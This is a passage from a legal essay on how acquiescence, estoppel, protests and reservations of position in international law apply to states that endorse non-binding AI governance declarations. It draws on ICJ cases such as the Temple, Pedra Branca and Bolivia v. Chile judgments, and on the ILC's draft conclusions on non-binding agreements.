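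Thailand argued that only minor officials had seen the maps. The Court replied that a government that shows such documents only to junior staff does so at its own risk, and that the foreign minister and the interior minister had seen them anyway. Thailand also argued that it had accepted the line by mistake. But anyone who looked at the map could see that the line ran well north of the promontory, and Thailand had accepted it without checking.

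Thailand's better argument was that it had held the temple all along and so had no need to object. The Court found that most of the acts Thailand cited were by provincial officials and could not outweigh the central government's consistent attitude. It gave much more weight to the prince's visit in 1930, when the French flew their flag there, plainly claiming the temple.

Siam did more than stay silent, although lawyers cite the case for the effect of silence. It asked for extra copies and later produced its own maps, which put the temple in Cambodia. The Court also gave a second reason, closer to estoppel. Even if Siam's acceptance in 1908 was doubtful, Thailand could no longer deny it, because it had enjoyed a stable frontier for fifty years while France and Cambodia relied on that acceptance. *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Alfaro* went further, treating the principle as a substantive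 rule under which a State is taken to have given up its right, if it ever had one.

The map prevailed over the watershed named in the treaty, so conduct can change the effect of a written text. But Siam already had a binding treaty with France, and the Court treated the map as the two governments' interpretation of it. A State that stays silent about a non-binding AI declaration has no such treaty, so the case is a weaker precedent for treating that silence as consent.

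### Brief silence and long silence

The chamber in *Gulf of Maine* also explained that acquiescence and estoppel both derive from good faith and equity, and that the same facts can support either, except that only estoppel requires detriment. A State that can show a loss will therefore usually plead both, as Canada did.

From 1964, Canada issued permits for oil and gas exploration on its side of a median line across Georges Bank, a fishing ground off the Atlantic coast. The United States said the permits were an internal Canadian matter. In August 1966, Canada's foreign ministry set out its claim in a letter to the US embassy. The United States suggested talks in May 1968, but it did not write until November 1969 that it could not "acquiesce" in any Canadian permits there.

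The chamber thought that the United States had been imprudent and that Canada may have had good reason to hope it would accept Canada's view. But the chamber refused to infer consent from a delay of about three years. A government that misses one deadline for replying to a claim about an AI pledge can probably still dispute the claim.

A much longer silence helped Singapore win Pedra Branca, a small island that Malaysia said it had inherited from the Sultanate of Johor. In its 2008 judgment, the Court accepted that a State can lose territory by failing to respond when another State acts as sovereign there, but only if the other State's conduct calls for a response.

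Singapore's counsel was Alain Pellet, who had given the ILC his example of joint debt relief some years earlier. Pellet (2007), in *Translated Oral argument by Mr Alain Pellet*, told the Court that Singapore had constantly acted as sovereign while Malaysia stayed silent throughout. Singapore also had a letter from a senior Johor official. When Singapore's colonial government asked Johor about the island's status in 1953, the official replied that Johor "does not claim ownership of Pedra Branca".

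The judges disagreed about how much the later silence added. The *Joint dissenting opinion of Judges Simma and Abraham* argued that neither Britain nor Singapore had shown its claim clearly and publicly enough to require an answer. The *Declaration of Judge Ranjeva* noted that the majority had no proof of a tacit agreement and relied instead on a "convergent evolution" of the two States' positions. The letter makes the result easier to accept, because Malaysia's silence was consistent with what Johor had already written. Similarly, silence about an AI pledge would mean much more if the silent government had once written that it considered itself bound.

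### Kenya's claim and the need for compelling evidence

Kenya argued that Somalia had accepted their maritime boundary by not objecting to it from 1979 until 2014. In 1979 Kenya's president proclaimed that the boundary ran along a parallel of latitude, and the UN Secretary-General sent the proclamation to all member States. Kenya repeated the claim in 2005 and 2009.

The International Court of Justice still rejected the claim in *Maritime Delimitation* (2021). It said that evidence of a tacit agreement on a permanent maritime boundary must be compelling, because such a boundary is "a matter of grave importance". The Court had previously found such an agreement only once, between Peru and Chile, where a binding treaty acknowledged that a boundary already existed.

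Kenya's main difficulty was its own inconsistency. When the president made his proclamation, Kenya's law on territorial waters used a median line. Under a 1989 law, the boundary of the wider economic zone with Somalia was to be set in accordance with an agreement between the two States. In 2007 and 2008 Kenya wrote to ask whether Somalia agreed with its line, which suggested that Somalia had not yet agreed. The Court concluded that Somalia could reasonably expect to negotiate the boundary later, and that Kenya's conduct had not called for a response.

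The Court also took account of the civil war that left Somalia without a fully functioning government between 1991 and 2005. A State's silence does not count as consent if the State was unable to respond. Kenya could not rely on its naval patrols either, because one of its patrol maps was marked "secret" and nothing else showed that Somalia had known of them. Somalia had also responded earlier than Kenya said, when its prime minister wrote to the UN Secretary-General in August 2009 that the boundary was not settled and that Somalia favoured an equidistance line.

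The Court has applied this high standard to maritime boundaries, which are meant to last. There is good reason to keep the standard high for pledges too, because a government that has made no binding pledge owes nothing until another State proves otherwise, whereas two neighbouring coastal States need a boundary somewhere. The Court might still apply a lower standard to a duty to share AI test results, since that duty need not be as lasting as a boundary.

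### What a protest has to do

A protest prevents others from treating silence as consent. It doesn't prove that the protesting State is right, and it needs no special form. The American note of 1969 and the Somali letter of 2009 were both enough to show disagreement. But the protest must identify the claim and reject it, because if a State expresses only vague concern, others can still argue that it accepted the legal point.

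An objection should come from someone who speaks for the State abroad, normally the foreign ministry, an ambassador, or the head of State or government. Thailand kept guards at the temple but did not deny Cambodia's claim through diplomatic channels, and the Court counted that failure against Thailand. If another government claims that an AI pledge is binding, an objection from the director of a testing institute at a technical workshop would be useful evidence, but a short note from the foreign ministry would be much safer.

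None of these judgments fixes how often a State must repeat a protest. One clear protest should be enough while the other State merely restates its claim. If that State begins to act on the claim or adds a new one, a new protest is sensible. A written reservation in a joint statement can serve as a standing protest. Repetition also helps the State making the claim. Each French note about the temple gave Thailand another chance to answer, and its silence looked worse each time.

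### Summits at which nobody objects

Suppose State D attends four AI summits in five years and endorses the declaration from each. The host governments call the declarations voluntary, but ministers from other countries speak of "our obligations" under the earlier ones, and D's delegates never object.

D's silence proves very little. "Obligation" is an everyday word for a political or moral duty, and a minister who uses it in a speech has not claimed that D owes her country anything in law. D also has no reason to correct the word if everyone in the room understands the text to be voluntary, so its silence fits that understanding at least as well as it fits consent to a legal duty. In the *Temple* case, by contrast, the map showed a line as the frontier, so Siam's silence could hardly mean anything except that it accepted the line.

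Acquiescence could even help D. If the hosts said at every summit that the declaration was not legally binding, and State E never disagreed, E would find it harder to claim years later that the declaration had bound everyone from the start.

President Macron's statement that he had obtained commitments "from all" after the Paris meeting is a real example of a loose description. It does not put the United States under pressure to reply, because he did not say that the commitments were legal or that Washington owed them to France. A correction would take the United States very little effort, but a court would infer almost nothing from the lack of one.

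D would need to reply once another government made a specific legal claim against it.

| What State E does | Does D need to reply? |
|---|---|
| Its minister tells a summit that "we all have obligations to humanity" | No, because she names no legal duty |
| Its technology ministry lists D on a website as "bound" by the declaration | It would be wise to, but D may never have seen the page |
| It asks D to confirm that the declaration is legally binding | It would be wise to, though the question implies that D has not yet agreed |
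| It sends D a diplomatic note saying that paragraph 4 legally requires D to report AI incidents | Yes, within a reasonable time |
| It accuses D of breaching that duty and suspends a treaty payment to D in response | Yes, promptly, because E is now acting on its claim |

Ignoring the diplomatic note would not automatically bind D, which may have thought the claim too weak to deserve an answer. But that explanation would become less convincing with each unanswered note, and even less so if D had meanwhile reported its incidents to E as paragraph 4 required. D's conduct would then support E's reading, as Siam's request for more maps supported France's.

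D can avoid the problem with one sentence: "D does not accept that the declaration creates legal obligations, and its past or future participation in these summits does not imply otherwise."

### Silence when another State departs from the pledge

In a second invented case, twelve States pledge that their national institutes will test powerful AI models before release. Three years later, State F announces that its institute will stop testing, and State G, another participant, says nothing.

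If the pledge was never legally binding, G had no legal right to defend and loses none by staying silent. F might cite that silence as evidence that the participants always regarded the pledge as political. The evidence would be modest, because governments also often ignore breaches of treaties when protesting would do them more harm than good.

If the pledge was legally binding, G has more to lose, because under the general law of State responsibility an injured State can lose a claim by acquiescing in its lapse. A few months of silence should not be enough, given how the chamber treated the American delay in *Gulf of Maine*. Ten years might be enough, especially if G kept working with F's institute and never mentioned the missing tests. F must also have departed from the pledge openly. If it had announced that testing continued while secretly closing the laboratory, G's silence would not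 count as acquiescence.

G's silence towards F would not release the other ten States. If State H also stopped testing, G could still object, and H could not claim that G had consented to something H had not yet done. H could point out that G had tolerated the same conduct from F, but G might have had reasons to treat F differently, such as that no company in F could build a powerful model.

G should word any protest according to whether it considers the pledge legally binding or political. If G considers it binding, it should say that F has broken a legal duty it still owes, because "we are disappointed" is too weak. If G considers it political, disappointment is the right word, because F could quote an accusation of lawbreaking back at G if G later wanted to stop testing.

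## How participants reserve their position, and what each form does

A participant that reserves its position answers a possible legal claim in advance, usually while adopting a joint statement, whereas a State that protests answers a claim another State has already made. The form of a reservation matters because words that keep a declaration from becoming an agreement may not cover what a minister promises at a press conference the following week.

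### Why it is not a treaty reservation

The International Law Commission's *Reservations to Treaties*, adopted in 2011, defines a reservation as a statement by which a State tries to exclude or modify the legal effect of some of the treaty's provisions for itself, usually when signing or ratifying. Suppose twenty States conclude a treaty that requires each of them to report serious AI incidents within 72 hours, and one State ratifies it "except as regards incidents in its armed forces". That State is a party to the treaty, but its reporting duty is narrower than the others'.

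A participant that reserves its position has usually accepted no duty that the reservation could narrow. It wants to stop others from reading a duty into the text, or to protect a view it already holds on another question. The closest equivalent mentioned in the Guide is a statement of non-recognition, in which a State joins a treaty but adds that doing so does not mean it recognises another entity that has also joined. The ILC left such statements outside the Guide's scope. It also made clear that its definitions do not affect the validity of any statement under the rules that apply to it, so a reservation of position is not worthless just because the Guide does not cover it.

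Whether a statement is a reservation depends on the legal effect its author intends, not on its label. If an AI declaration turned out to be a treaty, a footnote in which one State excluded a single paragraph could be a treaty reservation, and it would be impermissible if it defeated the treaty's object and purpose. A footnote in which the State denied that any of the text bound it would not be a reservation, because that State would not have consented to the treaty.

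States also make interpretative declarations to specify or clarify what a treaty means. A participant does much the same with a non-binding text when it endorses an AI declaration and adds that it takes "frontier AI" to mean civilian systems only. It has said how it reads the words without saying whether they bind it.

### Clauses that every participant adopts

A non-binding clause, like the one in the British-Norwegian statement of November 2026, is the simplest form. Since both governments adopted it as part of the text, neither has to prove that the other knew about it. But it covers only the text it appears in. If a British minister had separately promised Norway access to test results, Norway could argue that the clause did not cover that promise.

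Governments disagree about whether the ILC should offer standard wording for clauses like this. According to Forteau, some States suggested in 2024 that the ILC prepare lists of terms or model clauses, while Malaysia objected that any standardisation could limit States' flexibility.

A without-prejudice clause helps governments cooperate when they disagree about something important. The classic model is Article IV of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty. Seven of the twelve signatories claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the seven claims and maintained that they had grounds for claims of their own.

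Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, nothing in the treaty "shall be interpreted as" renouncing a party's existing claim or its grounds for one, or as prejudicing its position on another state's claim. The article's second paragraph adds that no "acts or activities" that take place while the treaty is in force can serve as a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim, and that no party may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The parties have therefore set aside most of the law of acquiescence for these claims. If Chile builds a research station in the area that the United Kingdom also claims, the United Kingdom does not weaken its claim by failing to object.

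The Antarctic Treaty is nonetheless binding, and the ban on new claims is itself an obligation.

The United Kingdom and Argentina used a similar formula in the joint statement they issued in Madrid on 19 October 1989. They had fought a war over the Falkland Islands seven years earlier and still disagreed about who owned them, but they wanted to repair relations. They agreed that nothing in "the conduct or content of the present meeting", or of similar later meetings, would count as a change in either government's position on sovereignty over the Falklands, South Georgia and the South Sandwich Islands, or as recognition of the other's position. Neither government could use acts carrying out what they had agreed to support its claim. They applied the same formula to their fisheries arrangements the following year.

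The Madrid formula is wider than Article IV in that it protects what delegates say during the talks as well as what they publish, so a careless remark about the islands would not have weakened either side's legal position. But it is also narrower, because it covers only acts that implement what the two governments agreed. If the United Kingdom did something unrelated to the talks, such as issuing a licence that Argentina regarded as a claim to the seabed, Argentina would still need to protest.

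AI declarations could use a clause of this kind on the law of armed conflict. Governments might disagree about whether existing law requires a human to approve each attack, and still want to test military AI systems together. They could write: "Nothing in this declaration, in the meetings that produced it or in any act carrying it out affects a participant's position on whether existing law requires human approval of each attack." A government that denies any such duty could then take part in the testing without conceding the point. If another paragraph required every participant to share its test results by 1 March, the clause would not exempt that government.

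### Statements by one participant

A participant can attach its own words if the others will not accept a clause. In June 2017 the environment ministers of the G7 countries met in Bologna, less than two weeks after the United States announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. They published a communiqué with a footnote in which the United States declined to join the sections on climate. The footnote allowed the other governments to keep their full text and made the American position hard to miss.

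An annexed statement gives a participant more space to explain its position, but it can become separated from the main text. The official copies of the Paris Call differ even in the preamble, so a participant with a reservation in an annex would have had to check that every government had published it.

An explanation of position is a statement that a participant makes for the record when the others adopt a text. The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018), a case between Bolivia and Chile, quotes an example. In October 1979, the General Assembly of the Organization of American States (OAS) adopted a resolution in favour of finding landlocked Bolivia a way to the Pacific. Chile's representative declared that the resolution "does not obstruct it or bind it or obligate it in any way". He added that Chile had often said it was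 willing to negotiate with Bolivia directly. Chile identified the text, denied that it had any legal effect on Chile, and left its own policy unchanged.

The United States was less precise in New Delhi in February 2026. It endorsed the summit's declaration, but the head of its delegation said that it "totally" rejected global governance of AI. That was a statement of policy, not of the legal status of the declaration or any paragraph in it. A government can oppose global governance and still owe another government a duty to share information. But the remark would make it very hard to argue that the United States had meant to take on legal obligations. The declaration contained little to reserve against anyway, since its participants mostly called for action rather than promising to act.

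An explanation works best if it follows some treaty practice. A treaty reservation must be in writing, come from someone with authority to represent the State, and go to all the other States concerned. Its wording must be clear enough for them to understand what it excludes. A reservation of position doesn't have to meet these requirements, but a delegate's unrecorded spoken remark will be hard to prove ten years later.

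### Separate accounts and refusals to sign

Governments can each publish their own account instead of agreeing on a common text, as Washington and Beijing did after the Lima meeting on nuclear weapons, and again in September 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Axios (September 2026), in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", reported that the American name for the talks was the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In the American account, both sides had agreed to this name. According to The Express Tribune (September 2026), in "China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation", the Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

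The difference in name probably has no legal effect at present. But China could point to its own account if the United States later claimed that the two governments had agreed to confine the talks to superintelligence, or that China had accepted an American view of where the technology is heading. Both governments acknowledge that the talks exist, so neither has reserved its position on that point.

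A separate account therefore protects a government only where it differs from the other side's version. Unlike a footnote, it also carries the risk that others may treat it as a unilateral declaration if the wording is firm enough, because the account is the government's own public statement.

Refusing to sign is the most direct form. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, and a year later many States did not endorse a declaration on military uses of AI. A State that has not endorsed a text has not consented to it, and this is clear without having to interpret a footnote.

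A refusal to sign shows very little about a State's legal position. One government may stay out because it finds the text too strict, and another because it finds it too weak. The British government complained that the 2025 statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Those objections were about the statement's content rather than about being bound by it. A refusal also leaves the State's existing legal duties in place. A State that rejects a declaration on military AI must still obey the law of armed conflict, including any existing rule that the declaration repeats.

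### A century of statements about the sea

Bolivia had more than 400 kilometres of Pacific coast when it became independent in 1825. Chile occupied that coast in a war that began in 1879 and kept it "absolutely and in perpetuity" under the peace treaty of 1904. In return, Chile paid for a railway from the port of Arica towards La Paz and gave Bolivia free commercial transit to its Pacific ports. Bolivia kept asking for a port of its own, and Chile repeatedly said it was willing to talk.

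In April 2013 Bolivia sued Chile before the ICJ, asking the Court to declare that Chile had a duty to negotiate in order to reach an agreement granting Bolivia "a fully sovereign access" to the ocean. Bolivia did not claim a right to the coast itself. Forteau, now the ILC's Special Rapporteur, was one of its advocates.

Bolivia relied mainly on a series of texts that it regarded as agreements, or as confirming earlier ones. The Court rejected all of them.

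| Date | Text | Content | Why it created no duty to negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Minutes of meetings in La Paz | Chile was willing to seek Bolivian access near Arica | No list of commitments, and an express disclaimer |
| 1926 | Chilean memorandum to the US Secretary of State | Chile had not rejected the idea of giving Bolivia a strip of land and a port | Chile did not address it to Bolivia or accept any duty in it |
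| 1950 | Exchange of notes | Bolivia proposed formal negotiations, and Chile was open to them | The notes differed on the main point, and Chile expressed only willingness |
| 1961 | Chilean memorandum handed to Bolivia | Chile quoted its note of 1950 | Repeating the earlier words added no obligation |
| 1975 | Presidents' declaration at Charaña | The two States would continue their dialogue | It was a political document |
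| 1986 | A communiqué from each foreign minister | The ministers would meet the following April | The communiqués were separate and worded differently, and neither mentioned sovereign access |
| 2000 | Foreign ministers' declaration at Algarve | They would draw up an agenda "without any exception" | It showed only a willingness to begin a dialogue |
| 2006 | Thirteen-point agenda | Point 6 was the "maritime issue" | Listing a topic does not create a duty to negotiate about it |

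The 1920 minutes are the most instructive. Chile's envoy had said that his country accepted new negotiations on Bolivia's access to the sea, but only if Chile won a planned plebiscite on two provinces it disputed with Peru. Near the end, Bolivia's foreign minister put on record that the declarations "do not contain provisions that create rights, or obligations" for either State.

The judgment does not explain why he added this. He may have been protecting Bolivia's position on the 1904 treaty. Chile's proposal began by describing that treaty as having settled every question left over from the war, and he could not have accepted that description if he agreed to nothing in the minutes. Later the same year, Bolivia asked the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, to have the treaty revised.

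Almost a century later, his disclaimer helped Chile. Bolivia argued that he had meant only the details of access, and that the agreement to negotiate stood. Chile replied that the discussions in the minutes went well beyond details. The International Court of Justice sided with Chile. It noted that the minutes, unlike the Doha minutes in the case between Qatar and Bahrain, did not list commitments, and that the Chilean envoy had not contested the disclaimer. The Court held that even if Chile had said something about an obligation to negotiate, its statement would not have been part of an agreement.

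The notes of 1950 contained no disclaimer and failed for a different reason. When States make a treaty by exchanging notes, one normally proposes a text and the other repeats it and accepts. Chile's reply used different terms from Bolivia's proposal. Chile was "open formally to enter into a direct negotiation aimed at searching for a formula", in its own translation, and it wanted compensation that was not territorial. It also referred to safeguarding the 1904 treaty. A government can thus avoid accepting a proposal by answering in its own words, even without an express reservation.

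Bolivia next argued that Chile had bound itself by unilateral declarations. It cited, for example, a Chilean president's statement in 1951 that his government's policy was "to give an ear to any Bolivian proposal" on the subject. The Court found that Chile had expressed willingness to negotiate but had never undertaken a legal obligation to do so, and that nothing in the circumstances suggested it intended to. The Court did not rely on Chile's further argument that a promise to negotiate cannot be purely unilateral because it takes two governments to carry it out.

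Bolivia's claim of acquiescence failed because the Court held that Bolivia had not identified any declaration that Chile had to answer in order to prevent an obligation from arising. Bolivia pointed to a 1979 statement listing the agreements it considered to be in force, and to a declaration it made in 1984 when signing the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In the 1984 declaration, Bolivia mentioned negotiations to restore its access to the ocean but did not allege that Chile was obliged to hold them.

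The estoppel claim failed because there was no clear representation and no proven reliance. Chile had also argued that estoppel applies only where a State's intention is uncertain, so it can never bind a State that plainly did not mean to be bound. The Court did not rule on this argument. It fits the *Chagos* award, which dealt with ambiguous commitments. If it is right, a clear reservation would normally defeat an estoppel claim based on the same text.

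Bolivia also relied on eleven resolutions that the OAS General Assembly adopted between 1979 and 1989. Chile voted for none of them. It joined the consensus on three, each time making a statement about the resolution's content or legal status. The Court held that joining a consensus did not mean accepting an obligation, because the resolutions only recommended negotiations and OAS resolutions are not binding in themselves. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether Chile's explanations would have protected it from a binding text, which limits the judgment's authority on the effect of explanations of position.

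Bolivia's last argument was that all these texts and statements together created an obligation, even if none did alone. Chile answered that "the whole is not greater than the sum of the parts". The Court agreed that combining legal bases that had each failed could not change the result. On 1 October 2018 it rejected Bolivia's claim by twelve votes to three, but said the two States remained free to continue their dialogue.

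This part of the judgment should reassure governments that endorse one AI declaration after another. A government that "resolves" to cooperate at five summits does not take on a duty that none of the five declarations contains. Repetition can still count as evidence within a single legal route, as it did in the French nuclear tests case and in *Chagos*. If Chile had spent the century repeating a clear promise instead of expressing a vague willingness, the repetition would have counted against it.

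### Each form against each route

The table assumes that the participant words its reservation clearly, makes it in time and acts consistently with it afterwards.

| Form | Agreement | Unilateral declaration | Estoppel | Acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding clause | Normally prevents one, because the participants state that they do not intend to be bound | Prevents one based on the text, but not one based on a minister's separate promise | Makes reliance on the text hard to justify, but does not cover later assurances | Explains silence about the text, but a specific legal claim made later still needs an answer |
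| Without-prejudice clause | Does not prevent one, because it protects existing positions and leaves new promises alone | Stops others from reading the text as a concession on the protected subject | Leaves no clear representation on the protected subject; other subjects stay open | Removes the need to answer acts that the clause covers |
| Footnote or annexed statement | Keeps its author out of the part it names; the others may still agree among themselves | Shows that its author did not intend to be bound | Warns everyone who reads the text not to rely on its author | Serves as a standing protest on the point it names |
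| Explanation of position | Is good evidence against its author's consent if the others heard or received it | Shows lack of intention if it deals with legal effect; a general remark about policy is weaker | Defeats reliance by States that knew of it, or should have | Serves as a protest if it identifies the legal point |
| Separate national account | Makes a common intention harder to prove, unless the accounts match | May itself be a declaration that binds its author | May itself be the representation on which another State relies | Contradicts the other account only where the two differ |
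| Refusal to sign | Prevents one for the State that refused, because it has not consented | Leaves no statement in the text to hold against it; its own speeches still count | Leaves no representation in the text; its own assurances still count | Shows distance from the text, but does not answer a later claim that the same rule binds everyone |

A government that wants protection on all four routes will therefore usually need to use more than one form of reservation and to keep its ministers from making firmer promises in their own summaries.

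### Whom a reservation protects

A treaty reservation affects only the relations between the State that makes it and the other parties. The Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), an unofficial copy of the ILC's text, refers in the heading of guideline 4.6 to the "absence of effect" of a reservation on relations between those other parties. If one of twenty parties to a treaty on reporting AI incidents excludes its armed forces through a reservation, the other nineteen must still report incidents involving their own armed forces to each other.

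A non-binding clause protects every participant, including those that would have preferred a binding text. A without-prejudice clause also protects every participant's own position, so governments with opposite claims can both accept it. A footnote, an explanation or a refusal protects only its author. State K cannot avoid an obligation by relying on State J's footnote. K's failure to add its own might even count against it, if K knew about J's footnote and had the same opportunity to add one.

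With only two participants, however, one State's disclaimer can protect both. An agreement needs a shared intention to be bound, so if one of the two refuses, there is no agreement to bind the other. Bolivia's 1920 statement protected Chile in this way. In a larger group, the others can still be bound among themselves, but they may not have wanted that. Suppose five States promise to limit the size of new AI models, and the one where the largest developers are based declares that it is not bound. The other four could plausibly reply that they never meant to limit their own companies unless that State was bound too.

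A participant that says a declaration creates no legal obligations will struggle to argue later that another participant owes it a legal duty under the same declaration. It should therefore consider what it might want to claim from the others before it disclaims everything. A footnote limited to one paragraph would leave it free to hold the others to the rest of the declaration.

### Whether the others' silence accepts it

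Under the Guide, a State normally has twelve months after learning of a treaty reservation to object to it, or until it joins the treaty, if that is later. If it does not object in that time, it has accepted the reservation and cannot withdraw its acceptance.

No such deadline applies to a reservation of position, and the participant making it usually needs no one's acceptance. If J declares that it does not intend to be bound, the others cannot change J's intention by objecting. Their silence may still help J a little as evidence that they understood the text in the same way, as the Chilean envoy's silence did in 1920.

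J needs the others' agreement more if it announces what the text means for everyone, for instance that "frontier AI" excludes military systems. The best comparison is the Guide's rule on interpretative declarations, under which silence alone does not count as approval, although in exceptional cases other States may show by their conduct that they agree. K could therefore say nothing about J's reading and still take a different view later. If K regularly left military systems out of its own reports, its conduct would begin to support J's reading.

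A participant unsure what a reservation means can ask. Pellet coined the term "reservations dialogue" for the informal exchanges in which States question each other's treaty reservations, sometimes without accepting or objecting to them. He thought these exchanges helped keep positions from hardening. A summit host could likewise ask a participant that gives a vague explanation of position whether it is rejecting a paragraph, the legal force of the whole declaration, or only the politics behind it.

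A reply matters when a participant reserves a right against someone else. In September 1921 Bolivia withdrew its request to the League of Nations, after a commission of jurists had found it inadmissible, but reserved the right to submit it again. Chile's delegate replied at the same meeting. He said he trusted that Bolivia was reserving only its right to negotiate with Chile, and declared that Chile would always oppose putting such a request on the League's agenda. When Bolivia repeated its reservation in a letter a year later, Chile replied eleven days later and again denied that Bolivia had any right to a port.

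## When a reservation does not protect its author

A non-binding clause is probably the best protection against a claim that a joint statement is a treaty, but under the ILC's draft conclusion 5 such a clause is only "normally sufficient" to identify the participants' intention.

The Special Rapporteur's first version did not contain the word "normally". If all the parties expressly indicated whether their agreement was binding, that was "sufficient". In *Presentation by Professor Forteau*, Forteau (2025) told a meeting of European governments' legal advisers that no further elements would then be needed. But in his second report to the International Law Commission, submitted a month earlier, he had mentioned that "generally" could be added.

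The judgments he had collected favoured the stronger version. In 2004, for instance, the European Union's Court of Justice had to decide whether guidelines that the European Commission had agreed with the United States were legally binding. France argued that the answer depended on their content. The Court instead relied on a paragraph stating that regulators on both sides "intend to apply" the guidelines "on a voluntary basis". It found this clear enough that it did not need to examine the verbs "should" and "will" elsewhere in the text.

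The word "voluntary" helped in that case because it described how the regulators would apply the guidelines. It would help less in an AI declaration that stated only that participants had joined voluntarily.

### Why the ILC added "normally"

Governments disagreed about how much weight a non-binding clause should have. According to Forteau's report, Romania and Czechia thought a clear clause outweighed any other evidence, while Ireland and Cyprus thought it might not settle the question on its own. Greece saw reason for caution because governments increasingly state that a text is not binding even when several of its other provisions suggest that it is.

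Fife explained that the drafting committee wanted a non-binding clause to carry significant weight, but not to prevail if other provisions contradicted it. The committee considered the wordings "generally" and "should be accorded substantive weight", then settled on "normally sufficient", a phrase the ILC had used in its draft articles on diplomatic couriers.

The committee also limited draft conclusion 5 to indications in the agreement itself. A footnote stating one participant's position, or an explanation that participant gives after the vote, therefore gets no special weight under that conclusion. It is still evidence of the participant's intention under the general test in draft conclusion 4.

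Some members wanted to go further and presume that a text with a non-binding clause is not binding. A State that claimed otherwise would then have to prove it. This would suit diplomats, who use these clauses routinely and want to know that they work. Opponents feared that it would let governments freely write what were plainly obligations and then disclaim them. They also thought a presumption would conflict with draft conclusion 4, which calls for weighing all the evidence together. Santalova adds that non-lawyers often draft these agreements, so a clause may not reflect much thought about the rest of the text.

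Another risk, which a member of the International Law Commission's working group had raised in May 2025, was that readers would infer that a text without a clause was binding. The drafting committee adopted no presumption in either direction and left the weight of a clause to be explained in the commentary. This probably makes little practical difference, because a presumption matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced, and it rarely will be if the participants have written that their text is not binding.

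Mario Oyarzábal objected to any qualification. On 6 May, before the committee had chosen its wording, he said that adding "generally" would create a tension within the draft. If a clear statement of intention is sufficient, judges have no reason to look for other signs of intention, and allowing them to do so removes the priority that the draft was supposed to give the statement. The same objection applies to "normally".

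His argument is persuasive when the only evidence against the clause is a firm verb or a grand signing ceremony. It is weaker when the text contradicts itself, because the participants have then expressed two conflicting intentions and a judge must choose between them. It would be best to confine "normally" to such conflicts, but the draft does not do so, and under Fife's explanation judges may examine other evidence.

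### Contradictions and exceptions in the text

Suppose two governments promise to warn each other about dangerous AI models. Paragraph 11 of their joint statement says that it creates no legal obligations. But paragraph 9 allows either government to take a dispute about a missed warning to arbitration, and the award will be final.

The government that missed a warning would argue that paragraph 11 also covers the arbitration clause in paragraph 9, so it never consented to arbitration. The other government would reply that they would not have provided for arbitration if there were no duties to rule on. The second argument seems better, because an arbitration clause is unlikely to be a drafting mistake, but a tribunal could accept either. Switzerland told the ILC that governments should make sure the rest of the text does not contradict a non-binding clause. If doubt remained, Switzerland was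 inclined to reject any interpretation that contradicted the clause.

The Swiss approach works well for minor contradictions. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 States set out principles for security in Europe, contains the word "agree" and rather formal final clauses. But it also states that it is not eligible for registration as a treaty with the United Nations, which is why lawyers generally regard it as non-binding.

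A court would find it harder to uphold a reservation that several parts of the text contradict. In 2017 a South African court held that an agreement with Russia on nuclear power was binding. It relied on the agreement's financial implications and on its clauses covering dispute settlement, entry into force, termination, and priority over later agreements made under it. A single sentence denying legal effect would be hard to reconcile with all of those terms.

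The participants may also make one provision binding on purpose, as in the Yaoundé Code of Conduct and the Jeddah Amendment on piracy. An AI declaration might do the same for confidentiality by stating, "This declaration is not legally binding, except for paragraph 7 on the protection of test data." A participant that leaked another's test data could not then argue that the declaration was not binding.

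If Forteau is right that one binding provision turns the whole text into a treaty, the governments might have to register it, and some might need their parliaments' approval. But the other paragraphs would still create no obligations, because the participants said so. The security agreement that the United States and Ukraine signed in June 2024 has a similar structure. It includes an annex that, by its own terms, creates no rights or obligations under domestic or international law.

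### Reservations that nobody received in time

A reservation does not protect a government that never tells the other participants about it. Suppose State J's delegation returns from an AI summit and tells its own ministry, but no other participant, that the declaration on incident reporting does not bind J. A court looks for a common intention in what all the participants could see, so it would give the delegation's report little more weight than the Bahraini foreign minister's later account of what he had meant in Doha.

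A late reservation still has some effect. If J announces its position eight months after the summit, the day after State K accuses it of failing to report an incident, K can reasonably say that J invented the reservation to escape the accusation. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of what J intended at the summit. But it puts K on notice, so K will struggle to justify any later reliance on J's reports. It also answers K's legal claim promptly, which protects J against the argument that it acquiesced.

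If J had already taken on an obligation, its later announcement would not remove that obligation. Under the ILC's guide to treaty reservations, a State already bound by a treaty can add a reservation only if the treaty allows it or no other party opposes the late addition. Similarly, Rwanda's notice of rescission to the United Kingdom failed because Rwanda had already agreed to give up the payments.

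### A promise made after the disclaimer

Even a clear, consistent and timely reservation may not cover what the government does later. Suppose State L endorses a declaration with a non-binding clause, and four months later its foreign minister writes to State M that L "undertakes" to send M all its test results on models that can attack power grids. If M accepts, L can't avoid the resulting agreement by citing the clause in the declaration.

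L could have asked for a wider clause covering "this declaration and any later communication about it". That would help if the minister's letter were vague, because M would have to read it in light of the clause. It would help little against a clear undertaking, because a State that has said it does not wish to be bound can still change its mind, and the later, more specific statement is better evidence of what it now wants. L's minister should have repeated the disclaimer in the letter.

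### Whether later practice can make a text binding

Suppose eight governments adopt an expressly non-binding text in which they promise to report AI incidents to each other within 72 hours. Two of them, N and O, do so without fail for six years. Their record by itself is very weak evidence of a legal duty, because governments are supposed to keep political commitments too. If compliance alone created a legal duty, a government that kept its promises would be worse off than one that ignored them, because only the first would be legally bound.

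The evidence would be stronger if N accused O of breaching a legal duty and O apologised and paid compensation, or if the two governments registered the text as a treaty. Lawyers disagree about what would follow from that.

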